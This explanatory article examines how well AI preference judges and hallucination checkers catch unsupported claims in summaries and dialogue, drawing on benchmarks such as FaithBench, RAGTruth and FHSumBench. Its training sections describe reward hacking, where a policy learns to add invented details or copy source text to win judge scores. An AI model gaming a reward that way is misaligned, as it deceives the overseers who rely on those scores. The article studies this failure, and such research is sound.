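# Do AI preference judges reward fluent but unfaithful outputs?

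## What preference judges are and what makes an output unfaithful

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained partly on grades. Once a model can produce fluent text, its developers grade its answers to questions and adjust it to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Human graders are slow and expensive. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) hired freelancers to check short machine-written biographies fact by fact, at a cost of about $4 per biography. Developers therefore use other AI models for much of the grading. A preference judge is a model that grades the overall quality of answers, either by scoring a single answer or by picking the better of two.

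Overall quality combines clarity, completeness, tone and accuracy, and an answer can do well on most of these while making a claim its source does not support. If the judge misses the unsupported claim or barely lowers the score for it, training on the judge's scores may teach a model to invent details.

### Faithfulness and factuality

Suppose a model has to summarise this two-sentence news item: "The council voted 5–4 to delay the bridge repair. No new date was set." Summary A is "The council narrowly voted to delay the bridge repair and set no new date." Summary B is "In a tense 5–4 vote, the council delayed the bridge repair until spring, citing rising costs." B is livelier and more detailed, but it puts the repair in spring when no date had been set, and the timing is what a commuter would most want to know.

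| Claim in Summary B | What the source has | Relation to the source |
|---|---|---|
| The vote was 5–4 | The same count | Supported |
| The council delayed the bridge repair | The same decision | Supported |
| The delay lasts until spring | No new date | Contradicts |
| The council cited rising costs | No reason for the delay | Adds |
| The vote was tense | A close count, nothing on the mood | Adds, though some readers would let it pass |

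Summary A also adds a word that isn't in the document, "narrowly", but a reader can infer it from the count. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) treats anything that follows from the document as faithful, so Summary A is faithful by that definition.

Faithfulness is agreement between an output and the source the model had to work from, such as an article, a passage or a conversation. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a claim c as faithful if an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to the given doc, c is true". A claim fails this test if it contradicts or misreads the document, or if the document cannot settle the matter. Factuality is agreement between an output and the world, which takes outside evidence to check. A claim is unsupported if the relevant source or evidence contradicts it or does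 not back it.

An output can meet either standard without meeting the other. If the council really did complain about rising costs, Summary B's claim would be true but still unfaithful, because it can't be inferred from the source. If the newspaper had misprinted an 8–1 vote as 5–4, Summary A would be faithful but false. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example, a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the games took place according to the document, a model that answers "Paris" is unfaithful to the document, even though the games really were held there.

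How much additions matter depends on how often they are true. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators compare each of 2,500 one-sentence summaries with the BBC article it summarized. Four AI systems and the BBC's own journalists had written the summaries. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations, the field's word for unsupported content. Most of these added material from outside the article, and over 90% of that material was wrong. The systems are old, so we can infer little about current models from these rates. Researchers still disagree about how to treat the few additions that are true. One system correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016 when the article gave no year, and Maynez and colleagues defended such additions when they improve the summary. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of methods for checking text against a source, counts even correct additions as inconsistent.

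"Contradicts" and "adds" are safer words than the standard terms, which papers define differently. Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it misuses material in the document and extrinsic if it brings in something new. B's "until spring" is probably extrinsic by this definition, since the word "spring" appears nowhere in the source. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines intrinsic as contradicting the source, which makes the same phrase intrinsic. Bang and colleagues use extrinsic only for conflicts with a model's training data, so both the spring date and the rising costs count as intrinsic. *TRUE* uses "faithful" and "factual" interchangeably.

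Contradicting a reference text is a more serious fault than going beyond it, and Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compare two grading criteria that treat these faults differently. Under a faithfulness criterion, an answer fails if any claim in it goes beyond the reference. Under a factual-correctness criterion, it fails only if a claim conflicts with the reference or is specific and false. Both criteria pass a bare correct answer and fail a wrong answer or a correct one with a false detail added, but a correct answer with a true extra detail fails only the faithfulness criterion. In quiz-style questions, where the reference may be a single name, many correct elaborations therefore fail the faithfulness criterion. Valjakka and colleagues collected human labels of factual correctness for 900 answers to such questions,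 then gave LLM judges prompts with one criterion or the other. For most pairings of judge and answering model, the judge agreed more closely with the human labels when given the factual-correctness prompt. Some apparent judge errors therefore arise because the prompt sets a different criterion from the one the researchers meant to apply. They note that faithfulness is often the right criterion for summaries.

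A hallucination rate can be the share of claims that are hallucinated or the share of answers that contain a hallucination. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) count wrong claims in long answers and wrong answers to short questions. Summary B's rate is 60% by claims, if "tense" counts as a hallucination, and 100% by answers.

"Faithful" also has an unrelated meaning. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) applies the word to chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In their typical example of unfaithfulness, a misleading hint in the prompt changes the model's answer, but the written reasoning never mentions the hint. A model could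 reason unfaithfully in this sense and still write Summary A.

### Four kinds of evaluator

An entailment classifier takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates whether the premise establishes the hypothesis. In *FENICE* (2024), a method for checking summaries, the classifier outputs the probabilities that the premise entails, is neutral about, or contradicts the hypothesis. The score is the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction. With the whole council item as premise, "the council delayed the repair until spring" should score near −1 and "the council cited rising costs" near 0, so the score separates the contradiction from the addition. FENICE's sentence-level version can lose this distinction because it compares a claim with each source sentence in turn and keeps the best score. The first council sentence alone doesn't specify the length of the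 delay, so the spring claim would probably score near 0 there and avoid the penalty for contradiction. Other classifiers return only a binary label. FaithLens, for example, labels a claim faithful or hallucinated based on a document and adds a written explanation, but the label is the same for a contradiction and an addition.

Longer answers usually mix good claims with bad ones, which a single label for the whole answer hides. A second family of systems splits the answer into atomic claims, each holding one piece of information, and checks them one at a time. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the usual steps. A model breaks each sentence into claims, and a search component fetches evidence for each one from a source such as Wikipedia. A verifier then labels each claim supported or not supported by the evidence, without rating style, and the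 system combines the labels into an overall result. Some versions use finer labels. In *It's All Training* (2026), a judge model extracts from an answer about Scipio Africanus the claims that he was a Roman general, that he was a Roman statesman and that he lived from 236 to 183 BCE. It then checks each claim against the Wikipedia article and marks it Supported, Contradicted or Inconclusive.

The best-known score of this type is FActScore, the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. ChatGPT scored 58% on biographies in 2023. Summary B scores two out of five, or 40%, and Summary A scores three out of three. Every claim has equal weight, so a wrong date lowers B's score as much as a doubtful adjective does. Min and colleagues also point out that a model can raise its score by stating fewer facts. The score excludes abstentions, where a model declines to answer (for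 example by replying "I don't know"), and ChatGPT abstained on 14% of the prompts. Results also depend on the extraction step. VeriScore, one of the tools compared in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), extracts only claims that someone could verify, so "tense" might never reach the verifier.

A reward model, by contrast, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Its developers train it on preference data, which are pairs of answers to the same prompt with a record of which one a person or another model chose. Training pushes the number for the chosen answer above the number for the rejected one. In the usual formulation, the gap between the two numbers determines the probability that the chooser would take the first answer. The record normally leaves out the reason for the choice. If readers picked Summary B because it was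 vivid, the reward model learns whatever features of B help to predict the choice, and the record doesn't separate the date from the features readers liked.

The remaining kind of evaluator is the LLM judge, a general-purpose language model with written instructions to evaluate text. To assess overall quality, it may score one output or compare two. Chen and colleagues use a judge that rates answers from 0 to 10. The judge in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) receives a prompt, a response and a rubric (a written list of criteria), and returns a score. For a comparison, the judge receives the prompt and both answers and picks the better one.

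An LLM judge can also test a single property. To check answers against a source, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, give each judge the response, the source and, where there is one, the original instruction. The judge returns a verdict with a probability. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, also give the judge examples: other summaries of the same article in which people have already marked the hallucinations. Under the paper's labels, "until spring" in the council case is Unwanted. "Citing rising costs" is Benign if general knowledge supports it and Unwanted if not. "Tense" looks like a candidate for Questionable, the label for unclear cases.

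Reward models are preference judges, and so are LLM judges instructed to rate overall quality. A judge given only a question and an answer may catch a false statement about the world, but it cannot test whether the answer is faithful to the source without having the source.

### How a score trains a model

Any of these outputs can serve as a reward, the number that reinforcement learning tries to raise. The model in training is the policy. A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Chen and colleagues use and describe. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, and the judge scores every one. The method then compares each score with the rest of the group:

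$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

Here r_i is the score of answer i, n is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. A_i is the advantage of answer i. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the policy writes four summaries of the council item and a judge gives Summary A a 6, Summary B an 8, and the other two a 7 each. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation about 0.71, so A gets an advantage of −1.41 and B gets +1.41. The advantage applies to every word of an answer, so training makes "until spring" more likely along with the correct vote count. Scores of 6.9, 7, 7 and 7.1 would produce the same advantages. A judge's slight preference for B can therefore affect training as much as a strong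 one, provided the preference is consistent and the other scores in the group are close together.

A KL penalty restrains the process by lowering the reward more as the policy's probabilities move further from those of the model it started as. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A coefficient sets the penalty's strength; Chen and colleagues used 0.001 for their eight-billion-parameter model. The penalty discourages any drift from the starting model, whether it makes outputs more or less accurate.

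Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairwise choices, without any scores. It takes pairs of answers with one marked as better and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. Developers often collect the pairs once, before training, and Amatya and colleagues observe that the pairs may become less representative of the model's outputs as the model changes.

Wang and colleagues model a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases (such as favoring length or a certain tone) and random noise. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. In their model, it occurs when training increases the bias term while true quality stalls or falls. Nobody observes true quality directly outside a controlled experiment, so a developer cannot tell from a rising score alone which term is growing.

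### How researchers measure a judge

Researchers compare a judge's flags with human labels to find out whether it catches errors like B's spring date. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that contain an unsupported claim. Recall is the share of outputs with an unsupported claim that the judge flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it is low if either is low. Balanced accuracy averages the judge's accuracy on unfaithful outputs and its accuracy on faithful ones, so a judge that passes everything gets 50% however rare the errors are. Chance-corrected agreement, usually Cohen's kappa, measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two annotators working independently for Valjakka and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.81 on 300 answers, which provides a human benchmark.

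Precision and recall can also describe answers. FActScore reports an answer's factual precision, which is the share of its claims that the evidence supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by a fixed target, capped at 1. For the biographies that Amatya and colleagues test, the target is 20 claims. F1 combines precision and recall, so a model can't get a high score by writing one safe sentence.

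Judges with the same balanced accuracy can make different kinds of errors. Liu and colleagues ran several judges on 2,675 responses with source documents, and two of them, the low-cost Perplexity Decider and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, tied at about 82.7%. Perplexity Decider missed 31.5% of the unfaithful responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the faithful ones, while GPT-6 Sol missed only 5.9% but wrongly flagged 28.8%. If their verdicts were used as rewards, the two would probably train a model differently, because Perplexity Decider would often fail to penalise unfaithful responses and GPT-6 Sol would often penalise faithful ones.

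## How well judges find unsupported claims in summaries

A judge can only mark a summary down for an unsupported claim if it detects that the claim is unsupported. Researchers usually test this by giving the judge an article and a summary and asking whether the article supports everything in the summary. The question covers only faithfulness, so a model that fails here is unlikely to do better when it also has to assess style and other qualities.

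### From entailment scores to LLM judges

The first automatic checkers had little human-labelled data to learn from, so their developers borrowed models built for other purposes. SummaC (2022) ran an entailment classifier on pairs of sentences, one from the document and one from the summary, and combined the results. Other methods generated questions from the summary, answered them from the article and compared those answers with the summary's. Later developers trained models for the task itself. AlignScore (2023) learned from several kinds of text-matching task and compared longer chunks of text. For MiniCheck (2024), researchers made up for the shortage of human-labelled examples by having GPT-4 write hallucinated ones, then trained small models on them.

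By 2025, a general-purpose LLM could detect unsupported claims from instructions alone. That year, Tamber and colleagues tested prompted LLMs and models trained for the task on four sets of human-labelled summaries, including one set of meeting summaries. GPT-4o achieved the highest average balanced accuracy, 77.4%, when it read each summary whole and reasoned before answering. A seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck reached 73.5%, and HHEM-2.1-Open, a classifier from the company Vectara with only 110 million parameters, reached 65.8%.

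Tamber and colleagues also ran the checkers claim by claim. This helped most of the small classifiers (AlignScore's larger version rose from 58.3% to 65.2%). GPT-4o did worse, at 73.0%, but with a different prompt. One rejected claim fails the whole summary, so wrong rejections add up. A checker that wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims would flag about 26% of faithful ten-claim summaries, if its errors were independent.

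### FaithBench and the effect of choosing hard cases

Averages like these include many easy cases. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) focuses on difficult ones. Its summaries come from Vectara's public leaderboard, for which dozens of LLMs had summarised the same short passages. Bao and colleagues kept ten models from eight families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They counted a summary as challenging if five detectors disagreed about it: Google's True-NLI and TrueTeacher, HHEM-2.1-Open, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo as LLM judges. They kept the 115 passages with at least seven challenging summaries out of ten, then removed passages that were garbled or needed specialist knowledge of European sports, which left 660 summaries of 66 passages.

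Eleven people labelled the summaries. Most were specialists in hallucination detection, and about half had published on it at leading conferences. At least two annotators read each summary alone and then discussed it. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha could be as low as 0 in the first round, so even specialists working alone missed hallucinations or disagreed about what counted as one. The final alpha was 0.748 for the clear categories, consistent and Unwanted, but 0.58 when the annotators also had to separate Questionable cases.

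At best, the detectors did little better than chance against these labels. GPT-4 Turbo had the best balanced accuracy, 57.7%. GPT-4o had 56.3%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had 44.9%, which is worse than chance.

Most of this follows from how Bao and colleagues chose the summaries. If three of the five detectors flag a summary and two pass it, either the three are right or the two are, so their average accuracy on that summary is 60% or 40%, however accurate they are elsewhere. With a four-to-one split, it is 80% or 20%. All five can be right only when they agree, and the selection removes most of those cases. A score near 50% on FaithBench therefore doesn't mean that a judge performs at chance on ordinary summaries, and Bao and colleagues warn against reading it that way. In the tests by Tamber and colleagues, GPT-4o with the same prompt scored between 80% and 85% on the other three datasets and 62.5%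 on FaithBench.

The selection is only part of the explanation, though. Three versions of MiniCheck were not used to choose the summaries, yet they scored between 50.5% and 55.0% in the original test. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, which was also not used in the selection, scored 68.8%, the highest of the unaided judges that Tamber and colleagues tried. Summaries that one group of detectors disagreed on seem to be hard for other detectors too.

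Borderline summaries also lower the judges' scores. Bao and colleagues gave each summary the worst label any annotator had assigned and counted Questionable summaries as hallucinated. Tamber and colleagues used the majority label and dropped Questionable and Benign summaries. Benign means that general knowledge supports what the summary added. These differences probably explain much of GPT-4o's rise from 56.3% to 62.5%, since both teams used nearly the same prompt.

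### Showing the judge what people marked

Tamber and colleagues' method, FaithJudge, gives the judge annotated examples. Each FaithBench article has ten annotated summaries, so the judge gets nine as examples and evaluates the tenth. Each example shows which words the annotators marked, which part of the article those words relate to, and which label the annotators chose.

With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy rose from 68.8% to 84.0%. FaithJudge caught 322 of the 396 summaries with an Unwanted hallucination and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent summaries. With more examples, the judge caught more hallucinations and raised only slightly more false alarms. Weaker judges improved less, and Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters reached only 60.8%.

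The gain also matters for comparing models. When all types of hallucination counted, Vectara's older leaderboard, which relies on HHEM, ordered 16 of the 45 possible pairs of ten models differently from the human annotators. FaithJudge ordered six differently.

Some of the improvement presumably comes from seeing which claims these particular annotators count as unsupported, or from seeing the same mistake already marked in another summary of the article. This help is legitimate, but it limits where developers can use the method, because FaithJudge needs people to have annotated several summaries of each article. That is practical for a leaderboard with a fixed set of articles, but mostly impractical for a training run on thousands of new ones, where the judge has to work without those annotations.

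### How many faithful summaries a judge flags

*RAGTruth* (2024) gives a better idea of ordinary summaries, because its makers did not select examples for disagreement. It contains nearly 18,000 responses that LLMs wrote from supplied documents, with the hallucinated words marked by human annotators. In *HARPO* (2026), Yu, Jiang and colleagues ran a range of judges on its test set while developing their own checker for use as a training reward. GPT-4o flagged 86.4% of the summaries that annotators had marked as containing hallucinations (its recall), but about half of the summaries it flagged were faithful according to the annotators (a precision of 50.3%).

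The test set behind these percentages holds 2,700 responses from six models across three tasks (summaries, question answering, and descriptions of businesses written from structured data), according to *LUMINA* (2025), a paper on another detection method. An even split would give 900 summaries. Most of the recall figures that Yu, Jiang and colleagues report for summaries correspond to whole numbers out of 204. For instance, 87.25% is 178 out of 204, and 91.18% is 186. So about 204 of the summaries contain a labelled hallucination and about 696 do not.

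Given its recall, GPT-4o caught about 176 of the 204 unfaithful summaries. If those 176 make up 50.3% of everything it flagged, it flagged about 351 summaries, including about 175 faithful ones, which is a quarter of all the faithful summaries. The same arithmetic gives approximate counts for the other judges.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Hallucinated summaries missed (of 204) | Faithful summaries wrongly flagged (of 696) |
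|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 86.4% | 28 | 175 (25%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.3% | 86.3% | 28 | 204 (29%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.1% | 87.3% | 26 | 177 (25%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 42.8% | 91.2% | 18 | 249 (36%) |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 40.3% | 96.6% | 7 | 292 (42%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32.1% | 97.0% | 6 | 419 (60%) |
| HA-GRM, the checker trained for HARPO | 81.1% | 60.8% | 80 | 29 (4%) |

Precision makes GPT-4o look worse than it is, because fewer than a quarter of these summaries contain a labelled hallucination. If half of them did, the same error rates would give it a precision of about 77%. The share of faithful summaries that a judge wrongly flags doesn't depend on how many summaries are hallucinated, so it better indicates how the judge would behave as a reward. The larger open models wrongly flag the largest share. In the Qwen3 family, the 235-billion-parameter model misses only 7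 hallucinations, compared with 26 for the 8-billion-parameter model, but it wrongly flags over a hundred more faithful summaries.

HA-GRM errs in the opposite direction, rarely flagging a faithful summary but missing about two in five hallucinated ones. Yu, Jiang and colleagues trained it from a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on RAGTruth's own training data. Its F1 on summaries is higher than GPT-4o's (69.5% against 63.6%), but its balanced accuracy, calculated from the counts above, is slightly lower (about 78% against 81%). Training seems to have made the judge less likely to flag summaries and not much better at distinguishing faithful summaries from hallucinated ones.

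A judge's accuracy also depends on the wording of the prompt. Tamber and colleagues tested GPT-4o on RAGTruth summaries with three prompts, and its balanced accuracy ranged from 75.7% to 85.1%. That range is wider than many of the differences between models.

Most of these judges date from 2024 and 2025, and small trained detectors have improved since. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács (2026) fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter model that reached an F1 of 81.8% on RAGTruth as a whole, compared with the 69.6% that Yu, Jiang and colleagues found for GPT-4o. But newer general-purpose judges can still flag faithful text too often. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol flagged faithful responses about as often as Claude Sonnet 4 flagged faithful summaries here.

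### Errors the annotators missed

A flag counts as a false alarm when it disagrees with the human label, but the label may be wrong. A larger model that flags more summaries might be finding real errors that people overlooked.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, re-examined 2,675 of the RAGTruth test responses. An LLM audit of every response differed from the original annotation in 1,546 cases. Two of the authors then reviewed each of those cases independently and settled their differences by discussion. They found at least one hallucination in 676 responses that the original annotators had left unmarked. The number of hallucinated responses grew by a factor of 1.68, which implies that roughly four in ten of the responses first labelled clean contained hallucinations by the new standard.

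If that rate held for summaries, about 280 of the 696 "faithful" ones would contain an error, enough to account for all 175 of GPT-4o's false alarms. But the rate is for all three RAGTruth tasks combined, and summaries may have fewer missed errors than the others. The "faithful" summaries that a judge flags also may not be the ones with missed errors.

Results on the corrected labels give a better estimate. Yu, Zhang and colleagues built a checker, also called RT4CHART, that uses the small model GPT-4o mini. It splits a response into claims and checks each claim against overlapping stretches of the source, then against the whole source. On summaries with the new labels, its precision was 66.8% and its recall 82.9%, so a third of its flags were still wrong. A second re-annotation, RAGTruth++, covers 408 summaries and answers to questions. Its annotators raised the number of marked passages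 from 86 to 865. GPT-4o mini, with a single prompt and no splitting into claims, had a precision of 86.1% and a recall of 63.0% against those labels.

If GPT-4o's 351 flags were correct at either of these two rates, between about 60 and 125 of its 175 apparent false alarms would be real errors. This range is rough because both rates come from a smaller model, and the RAGTruth++ rate covers a mixture of tasks. Still, it suggests that errors missing from the labels explain a good part of the low precision, and that GPT-4o wrongly flagged dozens of faithful summaries.

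The same correction makes recall look worse. GPT-4o flags too much and misses little when measured against the original RAGTruth labels. A smaller version of GPT-4o, measured against the most thorough labels, is usually right when it flags something but misses more than a third of the hallucinated responses. A checker trained on the original labels may also learn to pass whatever the annotators passed, which could be one reason HA-GRM flags so little.

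The new labels have weaknesses too. People reviewed only the responses on which the LLM auditor disagreed with the old annotation, so any error that both the auditor and the first annotators missed is still unmarked. A spot check of 70 responses on which they agreed found over 98% of the labels accurate. Reviewing only the disagreements also favours judges that resemble the auditor.

Whether some of the added errors count as errors also depends on how strict the reader is. Some are plainly wrong, as when an article reported an illness among 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, and the response said "100 passengers and 5 crew". In another case, the source called a country the easiest place from which to enter its neighbour, and the response called it a "common route". Many readers would accept that, just as they would accept "tense" in a report of a 5–4 vote. Unsupported generalisations of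 this kind are the largest group, at 39% of the newly marked passages. Mistakes in numbers or logic make up 25%, and inferences stated as fact 18%.

When a judge wrongly flags faithful summaries, the effect on training depends on which ones it flags. Random errors would mostly add noise to the reward, but if the judge mainly flagged paraphrase and generalisation, a policy could avoid the flags by copying sentences from the article. Tamber and colleagues note that a model that simply copies its source would pass a test of faithfulness but would not be useful as a summariser.

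### When the added claim is true

True claims that are missing from the source article are hard for a judge to catch, because it can check them against its training data instead of the article. FaithJudge shows signs of this. It passed 50 of the 84 FaithBench summaries whose worst fault was a Benign hallucination, even when given nine annotated examples.

Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, built a benchmark called FHSumBench to test this problem. They took summaries known to be correct and inserted a short Wikidata description of a person, place or organisation named in the summary. In one version the description was right, so a summary that mentioned Belfast now called it "a city of the United Kingdom". In another they used a description that belonged to something else, so Belfast became "a city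 in America". The source article contained neither description. FHSumBench has 1,336 summaries, about a third with a true addition, a third with a false one and a third with none.

The judge had to say which of the three categories applied. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random guessing. Asking it to reason step by step barely changed its F1 (0.464) and made it more likely to label a true addition as no hallucination. Larger models were not reliably better. Within the Qwen2.5 family, performance improved up to 32 billion parameters, but not from 32 billion to 72 billion.

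Qi and colleagues then read 30 of GPT-4o's mistakes from the step-by-step version. In 19 of them (63.3%), the judge reported no hallucination because it relied on its own knowledge or assumed that the inserted fact came from the article. In another nine, it called the inserted fact false for lack of evidence. In the remaining two, it made a reasoning error, such as correctly identifying an unsupported phrase and then giving the opposite verdict.

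The 63.3% is a share of a small sample of errors, not the rate at which GPT-4o misses true additions. The task is also harder than an ordinary faithfulness check, since the judge has to decide both whether the article supports a claim and whether the claim is true. And the additions are all descriptions attached to names, while LLMs add things to summaries in more varied ways.

Retrieval helped the judge correct some of these 19 mistakes. It corrected nine when it looked up passages from the article for each claim, along with separate background information, and 11 when it checked the article first and then searched for whatever was missing. Making the judge find evidence in the source seems to make it rely less on what it already knows, though GPT-4o's best overall F1 was still only 0.50.

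The seriousness of this failure depends on the purpose of the check. Accepting the addition "a city of the United Kingdom" does no harm to a reader. But a judge that accepts an addition because it sounds right is no longer checking the source, and its own knowledge may be out of date. If it had learned that building costs were rising when the council delayed its bridge repair, it might well accept a claim that the council had cited those costs. A policy rewarded by such a judge would learn to add background from memory, and the truth of those additions would depend on both models' memories.

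### Two judges, the same summaries

The figures so far compare judges with human labels. Developers often have no such labels and may trust one strong model as the judge, but the result can depend heavily on which model they pick. Sumit, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low-Resource Abstractive Summarization*, trained a 110-million-parameter model to summarise news in Bangla, then asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to evaluate the same 1,000 summaries. GPT-5.2 found hallucinations in none of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found them in 25.5%.

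The two judges also scored the summaries from 1 to 10 on several qualities. GPT-5.2 generally gave somewhat higher scores than Claude. The gap was small for coverage of the article's content, with averages of 6.46 and 6.26, and widest for faithfulness, with averages of 9.64 and 7.82.

To find out which judge was more accurate, five people evaluated 200 of the summaries without knowing the judges' verdicts. The judges had agreed on half of these summaries and disagreed on the other half. Where the judges disagreed, the evaluators agreed with Claude in 84% of cases and with GPT-5.2 in 38%. These figures add up to more than 100% because the evaluators could agree with both judges to some degree. The evaluators' hallucination labels matched Claude's 82% of the time and GPT-5.2's 41%. According to Sumit and colleagues, GPT-5.2 gave high faithfulness scores even to summaries with small factual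 inconsistencies.

The five annotators were co-authors of the paper, and the test covers only one language and one weak summariser, so it does not establish that Claude is the better judge in general. Still, a model of that size is unlikely to have written 1,000 summaries without a single hallucination. Sumit and colleagues also average the two judges' results, which gives a hallucination rate of 12.8%, but neither judge's ratings support that figure.

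The two sets of verdicts would have very different effects if used as rewards. If the judge flags nothing, every summary in a GRPO group gets the same reward and the policy learns nothing about hallucination. GPT-5.2's scores from 1 to 10 would probably still vary a little, but GRPO would magnify those differences, which might have nothing to do with unsupported claims.

### What the score leaves out

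When a judge gives an unfaithful summary a high score, it may have missed the problem, or it may have detected the problem and scored the summary highly anyway. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases by examining the judges' internals. They used two open 27-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, and SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries of news articles. Three experts had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria, including consistency, which is about whether any statement contradicts the source.

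The judges read the article, the summary and a description of the criterion, then rated the summary on the same scale. On 320 summaries set aside for testing, the agreement between the judges' consistency ratings and the experts' median rating, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.639 for Gemma and 0.532 for Qwen. An alpha of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Haldar and colleagues also recorded each model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, just before it produced its rating. They passed these through a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the activations as a large set of features, only a few of them active at a time. Using the other 1,280 summaries, they selected the features that were active unusually often on summaries the experts had rated highly, or on ones they had rated poorly. This gave 87 features for consistency in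 Gemma and 75 in Qwen. In Gemma, 66 of the 87 were associated with inconsistent summaries and 21 with consistent ones.

Finally, they trained a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts the experts' rating from those features alone. If the probe predicts the experts' rating better than the judge's own rating does, the activations contain information that the judge's rating does not.

| Judge | Agreement of its rating with experts | Agreement of the probe with experts |
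|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.639 | 0.557 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.532 | 0.694 |

For Qwen, the probe was clearly better than the judge's rating, by 0.16, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 on the difference. Qwen's activations evidently contained more information about consistency than its rating did. For Gemma, the probe was worse by 0.08, although the probes did better than the ratings for both models on the other three criteria. A developer therefore can't assume that the right answer can be found in the activations of a judge with a poor faithfulness score.

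The comparison slightly favours the probe, which learned from 1,280 expert ratings while the judge had only its instructions. Summaries of the same article, or from the same summarisation system, could also appear in both the training and the test data, so the probe may have picked up clues about which system wrote a summary. Haldar and colleagues found that such clues could not account for the overall pattern. The 16 systems in SummEval are older than today's LLMs and make more obvious mistakes, so it is unclear whether the same features would respond to a fluent summary with one invented date. The study also did not test whether the judges use these features to rate summaries.

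## How well judges find unsupported claims in dialogue

A conversation has several speakers who guess, argue, correct themselves and sometimes say things that aren't true, whereas a news article usually has one narrator who presents most things as fact. Suppose one member at the council meeting about the bridge said, "I'd hope we can start by spring." A summary that reads "The council will start the repair by spring" takes its date from the meeting but reports a decision the council didn't make.

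The evidence a judge has determines what it can check. For a summary of a conversation, the judge has the transcript and compares the summary with what each person said. For a chatbot's reply that must be based on a supplied passage, it has the passage and usually the earlier turns of the chat. In open chat, the judge has only the conversation. It can catch contradictions within the conversation, but otherwise it has to test factuality, using what it learned in training or evidence it finds itself.

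### Summaries of conversations

*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan et al., 2026) lists ten errors that can occur in summaries of conversations, several of which rarely arise with news articles. In its example, a person asks an AI assistant for a steak and mushroom recipe, the assistant offers one, and the person replies that it sounds yummy. A summary in which the assistant calls the recipe yummy swaps the speakers, and one that places the person's reply after the assistant's next question gets the turns in the wrong order. A less obvious error is to retell a speaker's claim as fact. The assistant wrote that it was looking up a recipe, so "the assistant began looking up a recipe" reports a search that may never have happened. Ramnath and colleagues don't count this error as a hallucination because it does little harm in casual chat, but they consider it a problem in, for example, a bank's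 record of a call with a client.

*TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported a similar fault. One summary stated as fact that airlines had forfeited the right to regulate themselves, when this was one speaker's opinion. Professional linguistic annotators checked 1,479 summaries that five LLMs of the time had written of broadcast interviews and city council meetings. Even in summaries about a main topic of the conversation, the best of the five, GPT-3.5 Turbo, made at least one error in 22% of its interview summaries and 11% of its council summaries. The LLMs tested as judges performed poorly, and all except GPT-4 did worse than smaller specialised checkers.

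Judges have improved on this test since then. Si and colleagues ran newer models on a version of the TofuEval data with cleaned labels and reported macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and hallucinated claims. GPT-4o scored 71.5% on the interviews and 76.9% on the council meetings. GPT-5.2 scored 85.4% and 79.8%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode scored 83.5% and 91.4%. GPT-5.2 also scored 87.9% and 72.7% on two sets of news summaries, so dialogue was not clearly harder for it than news.

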